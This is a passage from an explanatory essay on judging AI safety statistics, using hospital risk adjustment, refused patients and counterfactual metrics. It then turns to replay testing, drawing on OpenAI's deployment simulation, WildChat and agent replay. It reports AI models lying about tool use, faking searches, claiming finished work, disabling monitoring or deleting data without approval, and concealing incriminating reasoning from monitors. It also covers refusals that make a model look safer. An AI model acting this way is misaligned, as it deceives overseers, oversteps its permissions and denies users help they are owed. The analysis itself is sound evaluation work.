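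An exclusion for people in acute crisis would be harder to judge, because it would remove one reason to turn them away but also the public evidence of how the system treats them. For angioplasty, two cardiologists quoted by Healio suggest continuing to collect and review all cases while leaving the most extreme ones out of the published scores. An AI regulator could do the same, and publish the number of excluded conversations so that readers would notice if it grew.

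### When the same label means different things

Adjustment can also mislead when nobody is trying to game it. It assumes a risk factor raises risk by the same amount everywhere. If that assumption is false, adjusted scores can be further from the truth than crude ones. Statisticians call this mistaken assumption the constant risk fallacy.

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives an invented example of two hospitals that each treat 7,000 patients with the same mix of illnesses, provide equally good care and have 1,500 deaths. One hospital records its patients' other illnesses correctly, so the model expects 1,500 deaths and the hospital's mortality ratio is 100. The other often records too few, so the model expects only 743 deaths and the hospital's ratio is 202. The unadjusted death rates correctly show the hospitals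 as equal, but the adjustment makes one look twice as deadly as the other.

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, reply that this is an extreme case based on artificial data, and that what matters is the size of the effect in practice. They belonged to the research unit that developed the method, but their point is a good one. According to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010*, leaving other illnesses out of the adjustment changed the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of trusts. That is reassuring for most hospitals, but 16% is a lot if a bad score can lead to an inspection.

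The fallacy can occur even when hospitals record everything correctly. Emergency patients are usually sicker than others, so the English model predicts more deaths among them. But some hospitals admit many people with minor problems as emergencies and send them home the same day, partly to meet waiting-time targets. Mohammed and colleagues examined four hospitals in the West Midlands and found that between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency admissions ended on the day they began. Death rates were 46 per 1,000 among these patients and 107 per 1,000 among emergency patients who stayed longer. The hospital with the best ratio had the highest share of same-day emergencies in two of the three years, so its ratio benefited from emergencies that were not very dangerous. The hospital with the worst ratio had the lowest share in all three years.

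To find such problems, the researchers added interaction terms to the regression, which test whether a risk factor predicts death more strongly at one hospital than at another. They found no problem with sex or neighbourhood deprivation, and only a small effect for age. The effect for emergency admission was large. In one hospital and year, it raised the odds of death by 355% more than the national model allowed for.

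A failed test does not show what caused the failure. The label may mean different things in different hospitals, or one hospital may treat its emergency patients worse, in which case its high ratio is deserved. Mohammed and colleagues say that no statistical method can separate these explanations, so somebody has to investigate. One of their four hospitals was Mid Staffordshire, whose high ratio was a useful warning despite the flawed adjustment. A public inquiry later found appalling care there.

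The same label could easily mean different things for two AI systems. "Mentions self-harm" may usually indicate real distress on a general assistant, but on an interactive fiction app it may often describe a character. Suppose a fiction app is as safe as the average developer for each kind of query, with 1.5 incidents per million on ordinary queries and 125 per million on those from people in danger. A tenth of its queries carry the self-harm label, but half of these are fiction and no riskier than ordinary queries. The app would have about 7.7 incidents per million against an expected 13.85, for an O/E of 0.55, so it would look 45% better than average without upcoding or being any safer.

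Mohammed and colleagues suggest spotting risky variables by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age and home address would stay the same, but the number of recorded illnesses might not. An analyst could similarly ask whether a label would change if the same person typed the same words into a different chatbot. The developer's estimate of the user's age might change, and so might the length of the conversation.

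Some medical researchers have tried to avoid labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* predicts deaths from blood test results and vital signs. One hospital might label an unconscious stroke patient as a stroke and another might label the same patient as a faint, but both should get much the same blood results. The closest equivalent for chatbots would be for one outside body to run a single classifier over every developer's original text. That would stop developers from defining the same label differently, but a classifier that confused fiction with distress would still favour the fiction app.

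### Whether to adjust for vulnerability

It may be wrong to adjust for a risk factor even if everyone agrees on how to measure it and no one manipulates it, as a long dispute over American hospitals shows. Since 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The expected number is adjusted for age and illness but not for poverty.

Hospitals that serve poor areas objected to Medicare's fines for readmissions. They argued that a patient may return because she has nowhere safe to recover or cannot afford her medicine, and that a fine leaves the hospital with less money to help such patients. Leivaditis and colleagues make a similar argument about surgery: disadvantaged patients often arrive later in the course of a disease and have less support afterwards, and risk models capture this only partly. Defenders of the fines answered that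 adjusting for poverty would set a lower standard for poor patients. Under a compromise that Congress passed in 2016, Medicare now compares each hospital with others that have a similar share of poor patients, without changing the expected number of readmissions for any patient.

For AI, the equivalent question is whether a developer should be expected to have more incidents among minors or people in crisis. Suppose the average developer has 4 incidents per million conversations with adults and 20 per million with teenagers. Two developers match these averages, but one serves only adults, while 30% of the other's conversations are with teenagers. Their crude rates are 4 and 8.8 per million, so the second looks more than twice as dangerous, and the easiest way for it to lower its rate is to bar teenagers. Adjusting for users' age gives both developers an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of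 1.

But an O/E of 1 here means only that the second developer harms teenagers about as often as its competitors do. If teenagers come to harm five times as often because the whole industry has neglected their safety, the expected rate includes the harm from that neglect, and an equally neglectful developer still scores 1. O/E also doesn't show improvement shared by the whole industry. If every developer halved its rate among teenagers, the reference rates would fall too, and every O/E would still be 1.

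The case for adjustment is stronger where the extra risk would exist with any provider. A 75-year-old is more likely than a 50-year-old to die after heart surgery, even with the best surgeon. It is much less clear that a teenager must be at greater risk from a chatbot, since a developer can design its product for younger users. People in crisis fall in between. Some will come to harm however well a chatbot answers, but a bad answer can make things worse.

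Adjusting for vulnerability seems reasonable when comparing developers, because otherwise they could improve their scores by excluding the people most at risk. That does not mean the adjusted score should decide how much harm is acceptable. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the unadjusted rate among teenagers, and a regulator could compare that rate with a fixed target or the best developer's result instead of the industry average. Medicare's compromise of sorting hospitals into groups would be difficult to copy, because there are thousands of American hospitals but only a handful of large AI developers. A company with unusually young users might have no similar company to compare it with.

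## Counting the people who were turned away

Even perfect risk adjustment covers only the cases a provider accepted. Another remedy is to publish results for everyone who had the illness, whether or not they had the operation, so that patients stay in the record even if a surgeon refuses them.

Suppose ten of a hospital's heart attack patients each have a 40% chance of dying with surgery and a 60% chance without it. If the surgeons refuse all ten, the surgical record has four fewer expected deaths, but the hospital's heart attack record has two more. If surgery would not have changed these patients' chances of dying, refusing them leaves the heart attack record unchanged, so surgeons can decline futile operations without penalty.

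### Reporting by illness instead of operation

Dranove and colleagues, who found that bypass report cards harmed sicker patients, suggest that one problem was that the report cards covered everyone who had an elective operation instead of everyone with an illness. California and Wisconsin did report deaths by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that this changed which patients had surgery. But this is weak support for reporting by illness, partly because California's reports took effect only in 1994, the last year of the data. Both states also used routine discharge records, as the federal government had already done for every state, so the researchers expected the new reports to have little effect.

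Pennsylvania later tried the idea itself. *Focus on Heart Attack in Western Pennsylvania* (1996), by PHC4, the state agency that published the bypass report cards, draws on 39,256 hospital admissions for heart attacks across the state in 1993. The patient died in 9.9% of them. The figures include patients who had surgery, angioplasty or neither.

The report counted only inpatient deaths, which made up 39.4% of the state's heart attack deaths, according to health department figures printed in it. Another 21.4% happened at home, 19.7% in emergency rooms or outpatient departments, and 13.3% in nursing homes. A hospital could therefore have improved its record by sending dying patients home sooner.

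More than a third of heart attack patients were transferred from a general hospital to one that offered procedures such as bypass surgery. PHC4 adjusted for this in its calculations but still considered the two kinds of hospital hard to compare, and listed them separately. Transfers also affect the denominator. Pennsylvania's hospitals treated 35,893 heart attacks in 40,684 stays, and 4,249 of the patients died in hospital. The death rate was therefore 10.4% per stay but 11.8% per heart attack.

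Medicare's measure deals with both problems. It counts deaths from any cause within 30 days of admission and assigns each one to the hospital that first admitted the patient, regardless of later transfers (Suter, Li and colleagues, 2014, *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization*). Pennsylvania's current approach is easier to game. For heart attacks treated without a procedure, PHC4's *Hospital Performance Report* (2025) leaves out patients the hospital transferred elsewhere. PHC4 does publish the share of patients transferred, which was 18.0% statewide but 78.8% at Allegheny Valley, where only eight cases remained in the count.

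Illness-based rates are also less informative about individual doctors. Pennsylvania's 1993 report rated only hospitals and groups of doctors with at least 30 cases, and just 19 of the state's 2,387 solo practitioners had that many. Even hospitals are hard to tell apart. Suter and colleagues report that the median hospital had 40 heart attack admissions in three years. Of the 2,587 hospitals they could follow between two successive reports, 95% did not differ significantly from the national rate in either. A patient choosing a surgeon for a planned bypass would learn little from these figures, unless hospitals that treat heart attacks well also tend to be good at surgery.

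Nathan, Xiang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Performance of Hospitals When Assessing Disease-Based Mortality Compared With Procedural Mortality* (2020). They gave 625 US hospitals one risk-adjusted score for all their heart attack patients and another for those who had angioplasty. The correlation between the scores was 0.53. Of the 208 hospitals in the best third for all heart attack patients, 90 fell into a lower third for angioplasty patients. If the scores had been unrelated, about 139 would have.

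Some of this disagreement must come from luck, and angioplasty is only one part of treating a heart attack. But the researchers also found a possible sign of avoidance. Hospitals looked slightly worse when judged by procedure than by illness for heart attack patients overall, but slightly better for patients with cardiogenic shock or cardiac arrest. That would happen if, among very sick patients, doctors performed angioplasty on those most likely to survive. The gap varied widely between hospitals, in both directions, so it would be weak evidence of avoidance at any one hospital.

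Transplant centres can be selective about organs as well as patients. A centre that accepts only the best organs may have excellent results after surgery while people die on its waiting list. In December 2021, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which oversees US transplants, approved measures of care both before and after the operation (OPTN, 2021). The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024) lists four: deaths on the waiting list, acceptance of organ offers, failure of the transplanted organ within 90 days, and failure later in the first year. *Program-Specific Survival from Listing* (2018) instead considers a single measure that follows patients from the day they join the list. That measure would still leave out anyone the centre declined to list.

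### Rewarding the total benefit

Counting everyone with an illness makes refusals visible, but a regulator may also want to score a provider on whether it treated the right people. *On Counterfactual Metrics for Social Welfare* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a principal–agent model. A regulator (the principal) chooses how to reward a hospital (the agent), which then does whatever earns it the most.

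Each patient has an expected outcome with treatment, m₁, and an expected outcome without it, m₀. The effect of treatment is m₁ − m₀. The hospital decides whom to treat, and the regulator wants the best total outcome for all patients, including those who go untreated. Regret is the difference between the best achievable total and the total that results when the hospital pursues its reward.

| What the regulator rewards | Whom the hospital treats | Regret |
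|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of those treated: the average of m₁ | Only the patients who do best after treatment | Unbounded |
| Average effect on those treated: the average of m₁ − m₀ | Only the patients who gain most | Bounded |
| Total effect: the sum of m₁ − m₀ over those treated | Everyone who gains | Zero |

An invented hospital with 300 patients shows how these responses differ.

| 100 patients of each kind | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Lives saved by treatment |
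|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 98 | 99 | −1 |
| Moderate | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Severe | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The best policy is to treat the moderate and severe patients, which saves 40 lives. A hospital that wants the highest survival rate among those it treats, as under a surgical report card, will treat only the mild patients. It can then report 98% survival, although its treatment has killed one person and saved nobody, for a regret of 41 lives. There is no general limit to such a loss, because the patients who do best after treatment may be people who would have done much better without it. (With survival as the outcome, a hospital can't lose more lives than it has patients, but a measure such as cost has no such ceiling.)

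Rewarding the average effect prevents that. As long as somebody benefits from treatment, the hospital won't choose patients whom treatment harms, so the regret can't exceed the total benefit treatment could have achieved. But the hospital will treat only the severe patients, because adding the moderate ones would lower its average effect from 30 lives per 100 patients to 20, and ten people will die as a result. If the hospital is rewarded for the total effect instead, every patient who benefits raises its score, so it treats both groups and the regret is zero.

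Wang, Bates and colleagues conclude that a provider's incentives would match patients' total welfare if the reward both accounted for what would have happened without treatment and measured a total instead of an average. In the example, the first change alone cuts the regret from 41 lives to 10. The remaining 10 are lost because a provider can still maximise an average by treating very few cases.

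### When the provider knows more than the regulator

The regulator can't observe how a treated patient would have done without treatment. It has to estimate this from recorded facts, while the doctor can examine the patient.

For example, a young but frail woman might have a 50% chance of surviving without surgery and a 60% chance with it. The regulator knows only her age, and young patients have on average a 70% chance of surviving without surgery, so it would compare her 60% with 70%. Operating would raise her chances by 10 points but lower the hospital's score by 10, so the hospital turns her away.

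Her loss of 10 points is smaller than the regulator's error of 20. The loss on any patient can't exceed the regulator's error for that patient, because the hospital makes the wrong choice only when the patient's expected outcome with treatment lies between the true expected outcome without it and the regulator's estimate of that outcome. The average loss therefore can't exceed the average error. Wang, Bates and colleagues prove a similar bound, in which the possible loss shrinks as the regulator's information gets closer to the provider's.

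The frail woman's case shows that adjusting for an extra fact can make matters worse. If the regulator had ignored age and used an average for all patients of, say, 55%, operating on her would have raised the hospital's score by 5 points, and she would have had her surgery. Adjusting for age made her look like a patient who should do well anyway. A chatbot regulator that knew users' ages but not how distressed they were could make the same mistake.

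### Comparing large and small providers

A total gives providers the right incentive but is a poor way to rank them, because large providers help more people even if they are worse at it. In the invented example below, the small hospital is better with both kinds of patient. Lives saved are measured against no treatment, so patients whom a hospital saw but did not treat count as zero.

| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
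|---|---|---|
| Patients seen | 5,000 mild, 5,000 severe | 900 mild, 100 severe |
| Lives saved per 100 mild patients | 1 | 2 |
| Lives saved per 100 severe patients | 6 | 8 |
| Total lives saved | 350 | 26 |
| Lives saved per 100 patients seen | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Lives saved per 100 in a population that is half severe | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Dividing by the number of patients seen isn't enough, because the large hospital sees more of the severe patients, who have more to gain. Wang, Bates and colleagues correct the ranking by reweighting each provider's results to a common reference population, as direct standardisation does. In the last row, the small hospital ranks higher. Refusing patients who would benefit still lowers a hospital's score, as long as those patients are still counted as seen.

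### Applying the idea to refused requests

If an incident rate includes the requests that an AI system refuses, someone also needs to record what happened to the users who were refused. Otherwise, every refusal counts as a safe outcome. Pennsylvania's heart attack report was useful because it included the deaths of people who had no operation.

Developer A, from the earlier examples, receives 10 million queries a month, 1 million of them high-risk. Suppose half of the high-risk queries are about mixing medicines and half are about self-harm. If A refuses someone who asks about medicines, that person usually rings a pharmacist, who gives better advice than A. People who ask about self-harm usually turn to a worse chatbot or to nobody when A refuses them.

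| Kind of query | Queries (millions) | Incidents per million if A answers | Incidents per million if A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixing medicines | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| Self-harm | 0.5 | 120 | 200 |

If A did not exist, these people would have 9 + 20 + 100 = 129 incidents a month. The next table compares four policies with that figure.

| What A refuses | Incidents per million answered | Incidents after an answer | Incidents after a refusal | All incidents | Prevented by A |
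|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | 109 | 0 | 109 | 20 |
| Medicines and self-harm | 1.0 | 9 | 120 | 129 | 0 |
| Medicines only | 7.3 | 69 | 20 | 89 | 40 |
| Self-harm only | 5.2 | 49 | 100 | 149 | −20 |

Refusing every high-risk query gives the lowest incident rate as usually measured, but it prevents no incidents. The policy that prevents the most incidents has a rate seven times as high. Refusing only self-harm queries roughly halves A's rate, from 10.9 to 5.2, but leaves people worse off than if A had never existed.

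Rewarding the average effect would also fail here, because A could earn the highest score by answering only self-harm queries, where it prevents 80 incidents per million, and refusing the other 9.5 million queries.

The same accounting covers requests that a developer sends to another model. If A refused the medicine queries but sent the self-harm ones to a model that caused 60 incidents per million, there would be 59 incidents in all, and A would have prevented 70.

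### Why the alternative is hard to observe

The last column of the first table is the hardest to fill in. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) explains that judging a decision against its alternatives requires all the possible outcomes, but an observer sees only one of them. The same problem arises here because nobody can both answer and refuse the same person at the same moment.

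Comparing the people A refused with the people it answered would be misleading, because the filter refuses people who seem to be at higher risk. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but Sharma and Wilder note in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2025) that policymakers rarely have trial data on who would benefit most from help, and that estimates from other data may be badly biased.

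Chatbot users are harder to track than patients. A patient who doesn't get surgery still appears in hospital and death records, but someone who closes a chat window may leave no record of what happened next. If the person rephrases the question and gets an answer, the refusal shouldn't be counted as a separate case. Following users to other services would show more, but many people would reasonably object to that surveillance, especially after asking about something as private as self-harm.

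The number of incidents that A prevents also depends on how other companies' chatbots behave. It would fall if every rival began to handle self-harm well, even though A was no worse, and A's score might rise without any improvement in A if every rival began refusing these queries. If a refused user wanted to hurt somebody else, the outcome that matters is what happens to the victim, which the developer is even less likely to see.

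A developer could still estimate part of the effect by answering a random selection of harmless-looking requests close to the filter's cut-off, refusing the others, and asking users who had agreed to take part how things turned out. It would be wrong to do this with people in crisis or with requests for help making weapons. A developer that routes requests between its own models may hold both sets of logs, but the logs won't show what a person did offline.

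Whoever makes the estimate also needs to be independent of the developer. A developer that supplied its own figures could raise its score by exaggerating how badly people would have done without it, since that would make it appear to have prevented more harm.

### Why total harm alone is a poor target

A regulator could avoid estimating alternatives by counting only the harm that happens on the system and asking developers to reduce it. Developer A could then get a perfect score by shutting down. Its 109 incidents a month would fall to zero, while its former users would have 129 incidents elsewhere. A developer that stayed open could still improve its score by turning away anyone who might come to harm. A large developer would also look worse than an equally safe small one.

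Subtracting the incidents that would have happened anyway solves this only if incidents are all that matters. If ordinary queries led to 1.2 incidents per million with A and 1 without it, A could prevent about two incidents a month by refusing nine million requests for help with tasks such as spreadsheets and travel plans. Few people would want that, but it would improve A's score if the score counted only incidents.

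Wang, Bates and colleagues' model has zero regret only if the measured outcome includes everything the regulator wants for patients. Survival comes fairly close for emergency heart surgery. Chatbots have no comparable measure, so a regulator would have to decide how many useful answers are worth one more incident.

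## Testing every model on the same queries

An analyst can test several models on the same query by replay, which means giving each model a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and comparing the replies. This is more direct than comparing surgeons' results, since two surgeons cannot both perform the same patient's first bypass. Replay can show how often each model answers badly, but not what the user would have done after each reply.

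### Why replay amounts to direct standardisation

Direct standardisation reweights each provider's results to a common case mix, whereas replay tests every model on that mix. With 5% high-risk queries, both methods would give about 6 harmful replies per million for Developer A's model and about 9 for Developer B's, regardless of which queries each company accepts from its own customers.

The statistical version requires an analyst to sort queries into strata, and the analyst may sort them badly. Replay needs no strata, because every model gets the same text. A developer therefore gains nothing by labelling harmless queries as high-risk. It also gains nothing by turning away the people in most danger within a topic, as long as the set includes messages like theirs.

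Refusals can still make a model look better than it is, as they do in ordinary incident rates, because a refusal in a replay normally counts as a safe reply. Anyone who publishes replay results should also publish how many of the harmless queries each model refused.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people start using it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It has five steps:

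1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Have a grading model check each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, which gives a forecast rate for each.
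5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The team's work on earlier models was entirely retrospective.

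They compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use hard prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among harmful-content behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts.

This is encouraging, but there are only 13 cases, and only four of them come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Three of the six cases that the hard prompts missed concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

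Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
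| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team expected this to become much rarer, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

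Overall, replay was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that replay came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed a lot, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed little. This pattern is of limited use because a developer cannot know before release which behaviours will change a lot.

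After seeing the outcomes, the team also found two mistakes in its comparison figures, both of which had made replay look better than it was. The paper reports the results before and after the corrections, which makes the remaining findings easier to trust.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with the new model, and its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release) contains forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal use. Nobody outside the company appears to have replicated the test against real traffic, and doing so would require a developer's private logs. Anthropic's sycophancy test started from conversations that had gone badly, so it resembles OpenAI's hard prompts more than a replay of typical use.

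### Changed queries and imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions under which the model really runs. The researchers separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use:

- To measure the error from imperfect replay, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed rate on its own conversations with its real rate.
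- To measure the error from changed queries, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its replayed rate on its own.

Most of the largest errors came from imperfect replay. With perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the system that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

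The factor of 2.5 is also a rare measurement of how much exposure alone can change a chatbot's rates. Both replays used the same model and simulation, and only the conversations differed, having taken place two or three months apart. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, because the rarest behaviours appeared only a few times. Even so, someone comparing the published rates of two successive models could attribute to the model a difference caused by a considerable change in what people asked.

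Replaying more recent conversations might reduce this error. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. But OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of that variation.

### Traffic missing from the published rates

The rates in the table are not ChatGPT's overall incident rates. The study covers only OpenAI's "Thinking" models, and only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out:

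- conversations in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- use through the API, including other companies' apps
- coding work in Codex
- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments
- use by OpenAI's own employees.

In effect, these exclusions select exposure, but nothing suggests that OpenAI chose them to improve its figures. OpenAI says it excluded attachments because of technical limits, and privacy is an obvious reason to leave out Temporary Chats.

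The missing traffic could be safer or more dangerous than the rest. Office workers' questions are probably low-risk, but people may choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects they least want on record. The API serves both accounting software and companion apps. A coding agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot, such as deleting files. The forecasts and the real rates both leave out this traffic, so their agreement is not evidence about it.

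The gaps also make the rates depend on users' settings. If many people in distress switched to Temporary Chats, the published rate of unsafe replies about self-harm could fall while the number of such replies stayed the same.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers without access to a developer's logs can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains 1 million conversations, dated April 2023 to May 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its own recent models to check how well WildChat predicts real misbehaviour.

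The results appear in the paper by Williams and colleagues and in the blog post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). The two cover different sets of models, so their figures are not interchangeable. The table shows the average factor by which each prediction missed the real rate.

| | Paper (three models) | Blog post (five models) |
|---|---|---|
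| All behaviours, from recent ChatGPT conversations | 1.75 | not given |
| All behaviours, from WildChat | 2.44 | not given |
| Misalignment only, from WildChat, when the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Misalignment only, from WildChat, when the grader does not | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The last row is closest to an outside auditor's position, since developers rarely share a model's full reasoning. An error of this size is small enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but too large for setting an insurance premium. In the paper, using WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

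WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, as for the other behaviours. This is difficult to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for misalignment, because these six make up most of the misalignment categories. A few very large errors may dominate one average but not the other. WildChat may still be a poor guide to agents, because about 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

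Sheahan and Carroll then gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The resulting ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of those models were in the same order.

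An OpenAI model graded OpenAI's competitors, so it may have favoured OpenAI's own models. The researchers acknowledge this and repeated the analysis with o3 as the judge, which barely changed the order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could have the same preferences. The ranking's match with Petri's is better evidence against favouritism, though it does not show that either ranking reflects serious harm. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly measure ordinary failings such as made-up facts and poor judgment about when to refuse.

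The comparison also used the developers' APIs, which may lack some of the filters and routers in their consumer apps. A company that routes dangerous requests to a safer model would get no credit for that in such a test. To compare services instead of models, an analyst would have to replay conversations through each complete product and grade the reply a user would see.

### Replaying an agent's work

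An agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs, which may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier responses. When the imitating model had all of these aids, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them. A perfect imitation would score 50%.

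OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models this way, using the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting cloud data without approval, and GPT-6 Astra received 34. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it can't be due to a difference in tasks.

However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect better concealment. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier test, with the judge choosing the simulated run 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use, because outside customers give the model different work.

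A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Replay largely avoids this problem in ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of traditional test cases. Agent tasks are harder to disguise. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

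Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models handled safety decisions worse in tests than in comparable real tasks. Telling an agent what the test was for made a significant difference, but telling it only that it was being tested did not. Models that guess differently about the purpose of a replay could therefore score differently even if they treat customers the same way.

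### Whose queries form the standard set

Giving every model the same queries makes a comparison fair only for that mix of queries. The invented example below shows harmful replies per million queries. Model E has a lower rate than Model F on ordinary queries but a higher rate on high-risk ones.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 1 | 4 |
| High-risk queries | 150 | 100 |
| Standard set with 1% high-risk queries | 2.5 | 5.0 |
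| Standard set with 10% high-risk queries | 15.9 | 13.6 |

Model E has the lower incident rate if fewer than about 5.7% of the test queries are high-risk, and Model F does if more are. An accounting firm could reasonably prefer a test set below that threshold, and a mental health charity one above it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. A developer that chooses the standard set can pick one that favors its own model. Publishing results for each kind of query would let readers weight them by the mix that matters to them.

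A set drawn from one developer's traffic also reflects that developer's earlier choices. A company that bars teenagers, for example, has no teenagers' conversations to replay. OpenAI's method works well for comparing its own successive models, but if every developer replayed its own logs, the rates would again be based on different mixes of cases. Combining conversations from several services would help, but the combined set would still exclude people whom all of them turn away.

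Testing models on WildChat doesn't depend on a developer's private logs. But WildChat's users knew that researchers would publish their chats, so they may have left out their most personal troubles. The chats are also old and come from ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behavior of other companies' models as well as it does for OpenAI's, and they encourage those companies to check.

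Developers can also train their models on a public set. A model could then learn good replies to those conversations without becoming safer elsewhere. An independent body could guard against this by keeping part of the set secret and comparing each model's results on the two parts. A model that did much better on the public part would probably have been trained on it. The body would also need to add new conversations as people's habits change, and run some older models on the new set so that scores from different years remain comparable.

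### Users who adapt and failures that are too rare

A replayed conversation contains another model's earlier replies, and the tested model adds only one. The test could therefore miss a chatbot's tendency to draw a lonely user into dependence over several months. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting the rate of bad replies, graded one at a time, and harm that builds up over many replies may not show in any single one.

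New abilities also attract new requests. When a model first becomes able to manage someone's bank account, old conversations won't include requests to do it. The good forecasts for GPT-5 models came from a period without such a jump in ability, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if one occurred.

Replay can also miss failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its tests cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so behaviour that occurred once in 200,000 messages would have occurred 90,000 times a week. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

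Williams and colleagues propose that future versions replay many more of the riskiest conversations and then weight the results to match the normal mix, which could improve those odds. Researchers would again have to judge in advance which conversations are risky, and they would still miss any failure that no recorded conversation could trigger.

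## Who defines, reports and audits the exposure data

Outsiders can count some of an AI system's incidents from lawsuits, news stories and users' complaints, but they can rarely count its uses. Suppose Developer A, from the earlier examples, announced that its rate had fallen from 10.9 to 1.99 incidents per million queries. Outsiders would need A's logs to tell whether A had improved its model or only changed its mix of queries. A also decides what counts as a query, which queries are high-risk and which weeks the figure covers. Risk adjustment and replay don't remove this dependence, since both usually start from the developer's records. Federal rules make driverless car companies report crashes, but even there outsiders rely on the companies for the number of miles driven.

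### How New York checked its hospitals' data

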